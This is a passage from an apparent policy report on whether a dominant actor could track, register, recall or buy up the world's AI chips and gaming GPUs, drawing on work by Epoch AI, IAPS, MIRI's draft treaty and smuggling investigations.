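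Reinforcement learning suits scattered hardware better than other kinds of training do, because most of the work is running the model. Each machine can generate attempts on its own, using a version of the model that is a few updates old, and send back only the text. The largest such run identified in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) is INTELLECT-2, organised by the company Prime Intellect. More than 800 machines generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model, which took about four times as much compute as updating the model. The limit here is how fast the machines can produce text. Still, Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

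### Running many copies

Separate copies of a model don't need to communicate, so the number someone can run depends mainly on how many machines they have and the electricity to power them. One card can also serve several users, because it reads the parameters once and applies them to every conversation in progress. Arithmetic speed and spare memory then matter more than bandwidth. In the example above, a 32-gigabyte card has 17 gigabytes left after loading the 4-bit model, enough for about sixteen conversations of 4,000 tokens each.

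Even modest cards could produce a large combined output. At the speed that InsiderLLM measured, 100,000 RTX 3060s would produce 3.4 million tokens a second. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.8 27B took 28.8 minutes per test task at 64 tokens a second, which is roughly 110,000 tokens per task. Running all day, the cards would produce enough tokens for about 2.7 million attempts at tasks of that length. The 100,000 cards would be about 0.1% of the estimated 85.5 million in that group.

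A hundred thousand copies of a model are useful for jobs that split into independent pieces, such as writing spam, sorting documents or trying many inputs to see whether one breaks a program. They help less with a problem the model cannot solve, because most of the extra attempts fail in the same way. Old gaming cards would therefore be a serious concern for a monopolist worried about mass-produced fraud, while one worried about rivals inventing new weapons would care more about which models the cards could run.

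Groups of cards can also run a model that is too big for any one of them, but then the network limits their speed. Each card holds some of the model's layers, and every token has to pass through all the cards in order. If 46 cards in 46 homes held Amazon Ergo and each handover took 20 milliseconds, a token would take almost a second. In one room, with fast cables, the handovers would take a small fraction of that time. Slow handovers matter less for work that nobody is waiting for, because the cards can work on different requests at the same time. Prime Intellect's SYNTHETIC-2 project used this method over the internet to generate training data.

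### Training a large model on stockpiled cards

Training a large model from scratch takes the same 16 bytes of memory per parameter as full fine-tuning, along with weeks or months of arithmetic on thousands of chips that communicate constantly. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that several times a second, the chips analyse a batch of data, make a small improvement to the parameters and pass the update to one another. A chip with a slow connection delays the others. Someone with enough money would therefore gather gaming cards in one building and link them with fast cables.

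The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, simulated an effort of this kind by Chinese buyers. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* appears to date from 2024, since it discusses the US budget request for 2025 and treats GPT-5 as a future model. Its three scenarios run to 2035:

- **Baseline.** Chinese buyers import consumer GPUs legally and keep their purchases small enough to avoid stricter American controls. IAPS considers this likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking work and policy on consumer GPUs stays about the same.
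- **Massive investment.** Buyers spend heavily and keep broad access to the market. IAPS calls this implausible, because purchases on such a scale would provoke a response, and uses it as an upper bound.
- **Improved enforcement.** Buyers have less access to the legal market and have to rely partly on smuggling.

IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by roughly a factor of three. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and offered three to six times more theoretical performance per dollar. But IAPS estimated that a data-centre GPU would train large models about three times as fast as a consumer GPU in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Buyers would also face unsuitable drivers, awkwardly shaped cards and Nvidia's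 licence, which prohibits data-centre use of its gaming drivers. IAPS thought a substantial engineering effort could manage these problems, and cited reports that Chinese workshops were already refitting gaming cards with more memory.

Nvidia's published ratings allow a rough check of IAPS's speed forecast. An H100 has three times the 8-bit speed of an RTX 4090, in line with IAPS's estimate for 2025. But the next generation was already on sale that year. Nvidia rates its B200 data-centre chip at about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second and the RTX 5090 at about 838 trillion, a ratio of 5.4. By peak speed, the gap that IAPS expected in 2035 already existed in 2025, although speed in actual training may differ.

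IAPS also forecast that a stockpile would be enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly and, within five years, to match the compute it expected GPT-5 to use. Epoch AI now estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, only three times as much. The next table shows how long gaming cards would need for runs of these sizes. It assumes that each RTX 4090 has a third of an H100's rated 16-bit speed and that the cards sustain a fifth of their rated speed in training, which is a guess.

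| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | With 100,000 cards | With 1 million cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 week | Under a day |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 months | 11 days |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 years | 3 months |

On these assumptions, the forecast about GPT-5 looks conservative for a stockpile of 100,000 cards. The estimates in the million-card column are much less certain, because coordinating a million cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each would be far harder, and adding more stops helping once the work no longer divides well among them.

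GPT-4's performance is also now too low an estimate of what such a stockpile could produce. DeepSeek-V3.2 was trained with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute but scores 146 on Epoch AI's index, where the original GPT-4 scores 126. Training methods have improved, so a group that used as much compute as GPT-4 did should now get a much better model. IAPS expected a stockpile to fall short of the frontier, and that still seems right for all but the very largest stockpiles.

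Whether anyone would use gaming cards for AI depends on what other chips they can get, as IAPS pointed out. It expected a Chinese stockpile of gaming cards to provide at most about a fifth as much compute as the AI chips that China would make itself. A million RTX 4090s would equal about 334,000 H100s in rated speed, or a sixth of the 2 million H100-equivalents that Chinese owners already had at the end of 2025. Buyers who can get data-centre chips have little reason to choose gaming cards, but a monopoly that cut off those chips would give them a reason.

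The simulation covers cards bought from shops and distributors, but a monopolist that controlled production could stop those sales. Rivals would then have to collect cards from existing owners. The illustrative mix in the previous section includes 5.7 million cards of the RTX 4090's class, so a buyer who wanted a million would need more than one in six of them. Prices would rise long before they reached that number. The finished cluster would also be easy to notice. Even 100,000 RTX 4090s would draw 45 megawatts at their rated power, more than the 20,000-H100 site that Sastry and colleagues use as an example of a detectable one.

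### Training over the internet

The remaining possibility is to leave the machines where they are and train over ordinary internet connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a workshop paper, distinguishes two versions. In the first, large companies link several of their own data centres, which adds to the power of firms that are already easy to find. In the second, which is the one that could use consumer hardware, communities pool machines over the internet with no central point of control.

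Networking is the main obstacle. Epoch AI calculates that at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, sending and receiving one full update for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about eight days. The original training run involved some 235,000 updates, so repeating it at that speed would take about 5,000 years.

Researchers have found ways to train a model with less communication between machines. In one method, DiLoCo, each machine trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps and then shares one combined update. That cuts the traffic by a factor of 500 with only a small loss of quality, and would reduce the 5,000 years to ten. Sending the numbers at lower precision reduces the traffic further. But the copies drift apart between updates, and the loss of quality grows with the number of participants. Going from one group of machines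 to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

DiLoCo also requires each participant to hold a whole copy of the model, and an ordinary gaming card doesn't have enough memory for a model anywhere near frontier size. The company Pluralis Research instead divides the model among the machines, so cards with little memory can take part. It has trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model this way on a volunteer network.

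Decentralised training runs have been small so far. Epoch AI's December 2025 review lists three of the largest completed runs: Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, with 10 billion parameters, Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter Protocol Model, and Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion. They used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the largest used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. INTELLECT-1 is also weak by current standards, scoring about 98 on Epoch AI's capability index, close to a conventionally trained model with 1.5 billion parameters. The largest active network that Epoch AI found, Covenant AI's Templar, had about 1/300 of the training speed of a frontier data centre. It was then training a 72-billion-parameter model, which came out in 2026.

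The compute used in the largest decentralised training runs grew 600,000-fold after 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute for frontier runs grew about 5-fold a year. If both rates continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because saving bandwidth doesn't provide more machines, and somebody has to persuade the machines' owners to take part.

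Earlier projects give some idea of how many owners would take part. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project in history, uses volunteers' computers to simulate proteins and reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could complete a training run of GPT-4's size in 100 days if it lost nothing to slow connections. That speed equals the rated 16-bit speed of about 2,400 H100s, a tiny fraction of the nearly 10 million H100-equivalents in the gaming cards from the previous section. The comparison is rough, since protein simulation needs higher precision and the volunteers had older hardware.

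Paying participants might attract more computing power. Epoch AI also makes a comparison with Bitcoin, whose network earns its participants money and contains about $30 billion of equipment. Bitcoin machines cannot train AI models, but the same money spent on AI hardware could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, several times larger than Grok 4's. From these two cases, Epoch AI infers that decentralised networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000. The lower figure may be too high, since Folding@home at its peak was less than three times as fast as Templar. The upper figure depends on people buying new equipment, which a monopolist who controlled chip production could prevent.

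Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade, though it expects them to produce larger open-weight models some way behind it. A well-funded organisation would have more options than a group of volunteers. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models such a developer and finds that it could spread large training runs over many small sites, with a considerable loss of efficiency. A monopolist that watched only large data centres would therefore miss some training runs, and would miss larger ones as these methods improved.

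## Could the existing stock be inventoried?

No government or company keeps a full list of the world's AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that millions exist, with no known central tracking and only public estimates that are often very uncertain. A monopolist would have to compile a list from records that firms kept for their own purposes.

### The steps of a census

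An inventory would naturally start with the chipmakers, who know which server builders and distributors bought their chips. Convergence Analysis, a research group, argued in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024) that the United States could register new high-end chips with the help of only two or three firms, because Nvidia and AMD had over 95% of the market. An inventory of the whole stock would also need records from Google and Amazon, which design chips largely for their own data centres, and from Huawei, which would have no reason to help an American monopolist.

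Chips become harder to trace after the first sale. Nvidia usually sells to companies such as Supermicro that build the chips into servers, and those servers may pass through several distributors and resellers before they reach a user. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, point out that American law gives exporters little reason to look further down the chain, since criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. A census would need records from every layer of the chain, many of them abroad. According to Convergence Analysis, making foreign companies report sales to each other would require a drastic expansion of the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export law to some goods made abroad. The US government could threaten to cut off firms that refused, but its allies would probably object.

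Declarations from cloud firms would quickly fill in most of the inventory, because five American companies hold most of the computing power. Everyone else (universities, start-ups, banks, small rental firms) would have to report their own chips.

Inspectors would then check the declarations, which they could do by sampling. If an operator declares 10,000 chips and 100 are missing, an inspector who looks for 300 at random has about a 95% chance of noticing at least one gap. But a sample drawn from the register can't turn up a chip that nobody registered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists the places where such chips could be. Some could be in buildings that nobody has declared as data centres. Others could be inside a declared data centre, among the ordinary servers, in a room that supposedly holds no chips, or in a secret room. Staff could also move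 them during a visit to an area the inspectors have already checked. Inspectors therefore need access to undeclared sites and unlisted rooms as well as to the machines on the list.

The last step is reconciliation, which compares the chips made with the chips found.

### A remainder that nobody can classify

Suppose records from chip makers and distributors show that a country received 10,000 AI chips. The figures in this example are invented, but each line describes something that would happen in a real census.

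| Step | Chips | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries in makers' and distributors' records | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Cloud firms declare chips | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Other owners report chips | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Paperwork shows chips scrapped | 300 | 1,200 |
| Paperwork shows chips resold abroad | 400 | 800 |
| Inspectors find unreported chips in a university storeroom | 200 | 600 |
| Inspectors fail to find chips that cloud firms declared | 100 | 700 |

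The census has accounted for 93% of the chips, and 700 are still missing. Some may have failed and gone to a recycler without paperwork, and a bankrupt start-up may have sold some for cash to a buyer who took them abroad. Others may be in a cupboard or running in a hidden cluster. The records look the same in every case, so it is hard to tell an honest country with careless bookkeeping from one that is hiding 700 chips. Used chips that arrive from abroad without a record can also mask a real gap, because they raise the total found.

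Arithmetic mistakes can also produce a remainder. Epoch AI (2026) had not properly subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category in its public data on chip ownership. The correction removed about 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5% of the world total. In an official census, an error of that size would have looked like a secret stockpile nearly twice as large as xAI's entire stock of chips.

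A census with high coverage can still miss a lot of hardware. If it found 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, it would miss 200,000, more than Tesla reported having.

### The line at 16 H100-equivalents

The MIRI draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is the most specific proposal for such a census. It would require owners to report any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents to the national authorities, who would then bring it under monitoring. Inspectors from other countries would check that the authorities had done so honestly.

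The number comes partly from the treaty's limits on training. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. At 8-bit precision, with chips working at half their peak speed, the arithmetic for the largest unregistered cluster is:

- 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second
- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
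- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) = about 63 million seconds, or 2 years

Someone with 16 unregistered H100s could therefore break the approval rule in a week but would need two years to reach the size of a banned run. MIRI considers a two-year run impractical enough, and thinks the smaller runs carry little risk as long as the treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. If the 700 unexplained chips in the example were all H100s in one place, they would reach the banned size in 17 days.

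Cost is another reason for the line. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would cross it, and owning a few old consoles would not put anyone over it. The line also reflects what authorities can find, because smaller clusters are harder to detect. MIRI expects even clusters of 16 to be challenging to find, but says the limit may have to drop to 8.

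At the speeds given earlier, 16 H100-equivalents is 48 RTX 4090 or 308 RTX 3060 gaming cards. Whether such a collection has to be registered depends on whether gaming cards count as AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses the definition from American export controls, which is based on a chip's performance, its performance for its size, and whether the maker markets it for data centres. It acknowledges that this definition would fail if people learned to pool gaming cards for large training runs. Leaving gaming cards out of the definition would make a warehouse of 20,000 RTX 4090s legal, but including them would mean the register had to cover large internet cafés and animation studios.

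### How small a site can the authorities find?

MIRI thinks data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. It says the difficulty is unclear at 1,000, and it expects sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The plan by Scher and colleagues therefore starts with the largest sites and works down. The table gives their deadlines and the methods they rate as very useful to a government searching its own territory.

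| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline for registration | Methods rated very useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, satellites, interviews |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | The same |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Owners' reports, sales records, inspections, interviews |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 | Owners' reports, inspections, interviews, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
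| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Owners' reports, payments to owners, sting operations, black-market monitoring |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

Satellites and power records stop being useful for clusters smaller than about 1,000 chips. Below that, the authorities depend on what people tell them or on ordinary police work. Sales records also drop from "very useful" to "somewhat useful" at 100 chips, since a cluster that small might have come through a reseller or the second-hand market.

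Most of the chips would be registered within days, because the largest sites hold most of the computing power, but most of the clusters would take much longer. MIRI acknowledges that starting with the largest sites gives owners of smaller clusters weeks or months of warning in which to hide them. It compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect. The deadlines also look optimistic, since MIRI itself says it is "unclear" whether a site of 1,000 chips could be found, and it is hard to see why ten days should be enough to find all of them.

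Searching is harder for a government when the sites are abroad or another government wants to hide them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a secret site with 5,000 H100s, which would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. The world already has around 500 data centres with capacities above 10 megawatts. Over 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI, so a state could put the chips among ordinary servers. The paper concludes that tracking chips from the factory onwards is more reliable than hunting for buildings. That is good advice for new chips, but it doesn't help find a chip that was last traced in 2023.

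Scher and colleagues can assume that governments will search their own territory because those governments have signed the treaty. A monopolist would have that help at home and in allied countries, but in a rival's territory it would have to rely on satellites, spies and trade records. In the ratings for international verification, satellites are no help in finding clusters of 100 chips or fewer, and sting operations are no help at any size because other countries would see them as a breach of sovereignty.

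### Loose chips

The MIRI register would not include single chips or small groups of chips. Under the draft, governments need only make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of chips more powerful than one H100 and to notice when someone is assembling a new cluster. MIRI considered and rejected requiring every such chip to be registered. It expects few to be unaccounted for once the authorities have catalogued all the clusters, and it relies on whistleblowers to report anyone who collects them.

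That expectation is reasonable for data-centre accelerators, which people mostly buy in servers of eight, but it has no bearing on gaming cards. Even the RTX 5090 has only about 42% of an H100's 8-bit speed, so the sales monitoring would not cover it.

### High coverage, but not complete

Aarne and Petrie propose a census for a different purpose, to manage older chips that lack built-in security hardware. They would start with chip makers' records and any existing government registries. They expect "very high coverage relatively easily", because a few multinational companies hold most data-centre chips in a limited number of large buildings and already keep records for export controls.

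The threshold for registering data-centre chips would be low. A registry costs little to run, and if small clusters later proved more dangerous than expected, the authorities would already know where to find them. Inspectors would visit at random to check that registered owners still had their chips and had not added them to unregistered clusters.

Aarne and Petrie think it would be very difficult to prove that an inventory was complete and that no government had a secret data centre, particularly since a government can press companies under its jurisdiction to falsify their records. They hope to reduce the unaccounted-for computing power until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. That benchmark is less reassuring than it sounds, because the world's desktop graphics cards amount to nearly 10 million H100-equivalents, even if their owners could use only a small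 part of that together.

Like MIRI, Aarne and Petrie expect to find most of the computing power quickly and to miss some of it. MIRI worries more about what is missed because its treaty is meant to stop anyone from training a powerful model, while Aarne and Petrie think governing the most powerful systems of the day will usually be enough.

### What smuggling shows about the records

American export controls offer a partial test because, since 2022, they have given buyers a reason to hide chips from the seller. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

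Epoch AI estimated this number in two ways. It first counted chips leaving the legal supply chain, using cases from indictments and press investigations, which totaled about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered the total to account for possibly false allegations and shipments that never arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. Its median guess, informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that a quarter of the trade is detected, with a range of 10% to 80%. This gave a median estimate of 530,000.

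The other calculation started with the market inside China, where selling banned chips is not illegal. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each handled in a year, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports. This gave 700,000, with an even wider range.

| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% range |
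|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates are similar, but they are not independent. Zakaria started from Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled its calculation of the Chinese market on theirs. Grunewald and Fist had some evidence of their own. They found 132 listings for banned chips and servers on Chinese websites, with an implied stock of around 100,000 H100s, though they warn that some listings may be fake.

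Customs records provide a separate check. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but the gap is the size one would expect if exporters were mislabelling servers. Grunewald and Fist report that smugglers have labelled servers as tea or toys.

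Nvidia disputes the importance of smuggling. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes the company calling it "a drop in the bucket". Epoch AI's figure of 3% of world sales roughly fits that description, and would even support Aarne and Petrie's expectation of very high coverage. But the missing chips are concentrated in China, the country an American monopolist would worry about most, where they make up perhaps a third of the country's total.

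One case shows how chips can disappear after passing an inspection. A Chinese company ordered about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, through a broker in Malaysia. The broker helped it set up a Malaysian shell company with a website and an email address, then rented space in a local data centre so that the chips would be there if Nvidia's staff visited. According to Epoch AI, the order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit by Nvidia. Some weeks later the chips went to China. A register based on that visit would have been correct at the time, but would still have listed the chips in Malaysia after they left.

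The closest thing yet to a public reconciliation of chips imported with chips found involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents out Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request, it found about 86,000, which is 50,000 (37%) fewer than Megaspeed had imported. Nvidia said it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

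Nvidia has since visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and says it has now located "substantially" all of the chips, but it has not published a count for those sites. Megaspeed denies smuggling any. Jensen Huang told the US Senate that Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because it resisted inspections (The News International, *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says*, 2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). A year after the audit, Nvidia, a single known customer and the US government had not settled in public where 50,000 chips were. Nvidia has since announced that cloud companies outside the United States must verify the identity and location of their chips (Faisal, *Nvidia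 Makes Foreign Neoclouds Track GPUs With Fleet Intelligence*, 2026).

Physical limits can expose false records that a check of the paperwork would miss. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok firm reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Another approach is to estimate how much computing a country's AI companies must be doing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used this method for China and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with 2.7 million from counting chips and foreign cloud rentals. The author admits that the method involved a good deal of guesswork, so the close match may be luck.

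The export controls are an imperfect guide to how well a census would work. They never required owners to register their chips, and the agency responsible for them has very few staff abroad, with one officer covering all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. A well-funded census with legal force would miss fewer chips. But owners would have a much stronger reason to hide their chips from a monopoly that wanted to end their AI work than smugglers have so far had to evade a trade restriction.

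### National phone registries

Phones are the main precedent for registering consumer electronics on a national scale. Every phone has an IMEI, a 15-digit identity number that it sends to the mobile network when it connects. The operator can compare the number with a central list and refuse service.

Turkey has run such a list since 2006. It enrolled phones already in use largely through the mobile operators, whose networks had detected their numbers. Where several phones shared a copied number, the regulator tied the number to particular subscribers. A phone bought abroad now stops working after 120 days unless the owner registers it and pays a fee, which had risen to around $1,000 by 2025. In the early 2010s the regulator listed roughly 130 million legitimate numbers and had blocked about 14 million. Turkey had only about 65 million mobile subscriptions at the time, so a large share of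 the listed phones were probably broken, abroad or in drawers. The system recorded when phones came into use but seldom when they went out of use. In the same way, scrapped chips would leave a chip census with entries that can't be matched to working chips.

Pakistan's system, which began blocking phones around the start of 2019, also let phones already on the network stay there. Phones with fake or duplicate identification numbers kept working, but only with the SIM card they had been using. The regulator says it has since blocked tens of millions of fake or duplicate numbers. Travellers could at first register one imported phone without paying duty, and dealers soon began fraudulently using passengers' personal details to register phones they meant to sell. The government withdrew the exemption in 2019.

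India's register is narrower. It became nationwide in 2023 and mainly blocks phones that people report as lost or stolen, about 4.2 million by December 2025. Makers and importers must also register the identity number of each new phone before selling it. In 2009, the government dealt with phones already in use by ordering operators to cut off those without a valid number, an estimated 25 million. The industry offered to write a valid number into such phones for a small fee. Identity numbers still remained unreliable. In 2020, police in the city of Meerut found more than 13,000 phones with the same number.

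These countries enrolled most existing phones without visiting anyone's home, and blocked many others. This worked because a phone isn't much use as a phone unless it connects to one of a few licensed networks. The government licenses the operators, who hold the data, and each connection updates the record.

A graphics card has a serial number but never has to report it to a licensed company. An internet provider sees only the customer's router and can't tell whether the PC behind it contains an RTX 4090 or no graphics card at all. A card can also run a model with no internet connection. Even a phone registry blocks only mobile service, so a blocked phone can still use Wi-Fi and run a small AI model. A registry of cards would have to rely on shops, which know little about a card after selling it, and on owners, who would gain nothing by coming forward. Even if owners registered 95% of the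 estimated 190 million desktop boards, the list would be missing 9.5 million, with a combined rating of nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents.

### Privacy and thresholds

A register of graphics cards would also list tens of millions of gamers, designers and students, with their addresses. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that monitoring consumer hardware could infringe privacy rights. A register would probably meet the kind of opposition India faced in December 2025, when it ordered phone makers to install the app linked to its phone register on every new phone. Critics called the app a surveillance tool, and the government dropped the order within days.

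The usual reply is that a threshold can exempt individuals. If the threshold were 16 H100-equivalents, someone with one gaming PC, or even ten, would not have to deal with the authorities. Aarne and Petrie, who would probably exempt consumer cards, suggest that officials could still look for stockpiling by asking distributors to prove that a random sample of cards went to ordinary customers. This would place the burden on a few companies rather than on their customers.

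A threshold protects privacy because the authorities don't look below it, but that also makes it easier to evade them. A group could put 47 RTX 4090s at each of 100 addresses, keeping every site just under the threshold while having about 1,570 H100-equivalents in total. The MIRI draft would treat the sites as one cluster if they were networked, but inspectors visiting any one of them would find nothing illegal. Slow connections between the sites would hamper training but would hardly matter to a group that only wanted to run many copies of a finished model. To find such a group, the authorities would need an informant, a suspicious pattern of purchases, or the power to inspect small private collections, which is the intrusion the threshold was meant to avoid.

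## Could it be recalled, bought up or moved?

A register records where chips are but leaves them in their owners' possession. A monopolist could remove them through consolidation, in which owners move their chips to a monitored site but still own them and use them remotely. It could run a voluntary buyback and pay anyone who chose to sell. Or it could order compulsory surrender and punish people who kept the hardware. Governments often mix these methods. Under the Government of Canada's *Firearms Buyback Program*, owners of banned guns need not claim compensation, but they risk prosecution if they don't dispose of or deactivate their guns before an amnesty ends.

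### Moving clusters into monitored sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies mainly on consolidation. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would usually stay where they are, and the authorities would add tamper-proof cameras, bandwidth limits and physical security. Clusters with fewer than 1,000 would move to a manageable number of secure sites. The draft has no firm rule for sizes in between, but any site that the authorities couldn't secure would have to give up its chips.

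Suppose a university owns 200 H100s, in 25 servers that weigh about 130 kilograms each. The university would give the coalition's technical body at least 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Its staff would then disconnect the servers and load them onto one truck. Inspectors would check the serial numbers and could travel with the shipment. Once technicians had reinstalled the servers, researchers would log in over the internet. Inspectors would count any broken chips as working until they had certified the chips' destruction, so that nobody could write off a chip and repair it later.

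Moving the chips would be easier than powering them at their new sites. Each H100 needs about 1.25 kilowatts, including server power, so a million would need 1.25 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments might have to build more data-centre space first. They also propose that governments prepare secure sites and train staff before the agreement takes effect.

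Consolidation would follow the same deadlines as registration, from Day 1 for the largest clusters to Year 2 for the smallest. To stop anyone from smuggling chips out, inspectors would go to every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on Day 1, with help from aerial surveillance. The authorities would still be moving smaller clusters on Day 100.

The treaty text is stricter than this timetable and gives governments 120 days to consolidate every cluster above 16. The notes published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggest a slower start, with ten days for data centres above 100,000 and another 30 days for those above 10,000. For the smallest clusters, two years seems more realistic than 120 days, because the authorities would still be looking for them.

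Most of the computing power would not have to move, because the five big cloud companies own most of it and keep much of it in very large buildings. Other owners would have to use their relocated chips remotely, which Scher and colleagues don't consider a heavy burden because cloud customers already work that way. But cloud customers choose their provider, while under a monopoly the monopolist or its allies would hold a rival's chips. Chips in a few known places are also easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage but a rival would object to.

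Aarne and Petrie hope to recall only "some fraction" of data-centre chips for their retrofit, and think recalling consumer GPUs would probably be impractical.

### What a buyback would cost

Multiplying the prices in Epoch AI's table of chip sales by the number of chips sold gives a total of $304 billion for about 18 million H100-equivalents, from 2022 to an incomplete final quarter of 2025. Nvidia's chips account for about $241 billion of that, which is plausible because Epoch AI says Nvidia reported $263.5 billion in computing revenue over nearly the same period.

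In 2025, buyers paid an average of about $13,800 per H100-equivalent. Pricing the chips missing from the table at that average would bring the total cost to about $330 billion for everything sold by the end of 2025, and $480 billion for the estimated 31 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026.

For gaming cards, the estimate below applies Nvidia's launch prices to the illustrative mix of 190 million boards used earlier: $249 for the GTX 1060, $329 for the RTX 3060, $599 for the RTX 4070 and $1,599 for the RTX 4090. The last column compares each bill with the $770 billion that the large cloud firms are projected to spend on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, as reported by Bogaart and colleagues.

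| What the monopolist buys | H100-equivalents (millions) | Cost ($ billions) | Share of cloud firms' 2026 spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accelerators sold by the end of 2025 | 20 | 330 | 43% |
| All accelerators sold by mid-2026 | 31 | 480 | 62% |
| 5.7 million cards of the RTX 4090's class | 1.9 | 9 | 1% |
| 28.5 million cards of the RTX 4070's class or better | 4.6 | 23 | 3% |
| All 190 million desktop graphics cards | 9.7 | 70 | 9% |

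At these prices, a rich government could afford any of the purchases. The RTX 4090 group is the best value, at about $4,800 per H100-equivalent. The GTX 1060 group would not be worth buying, because it would cost $19 billion and remove only 0.7 million H100-equivalents.

An American monopolist that trusted the five big cloud firms would need to buy only the other 29% of accelerators, for around $95 billion. But some of those belong to Chinese owners, whose government would be very unlikely to let them sell to a foreign monopoly.

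The accelerator total is probably too low. Epoch AI's table lists Google's TPUv7 at about $5,000 per H100-equivalent and Amazon's Trainium2 at about $5,900, compared with $17,000 for Nvidia's B300. The lower figures seem to be what Google and Amazon pay to have the chips made. Valuing all their chips at Nvidia's price would add more than $50 billion. None of these figures includes the servers around the chips or the business their owners would lose.

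The graphics-card total omits laptops and consoles, whose owners would have to hand over the whole machine. Sony launched the PlayStation 5 at $499, so buying back 80 million at that price would cost about $40 billion, more than half the total for desktop cards.

### Why sellers would ask for more

These estimates use the prices people paid when they could expect to buy another chip later. A monopolist that had closed the factories would be buying from owners who could not replace the chips they sold.

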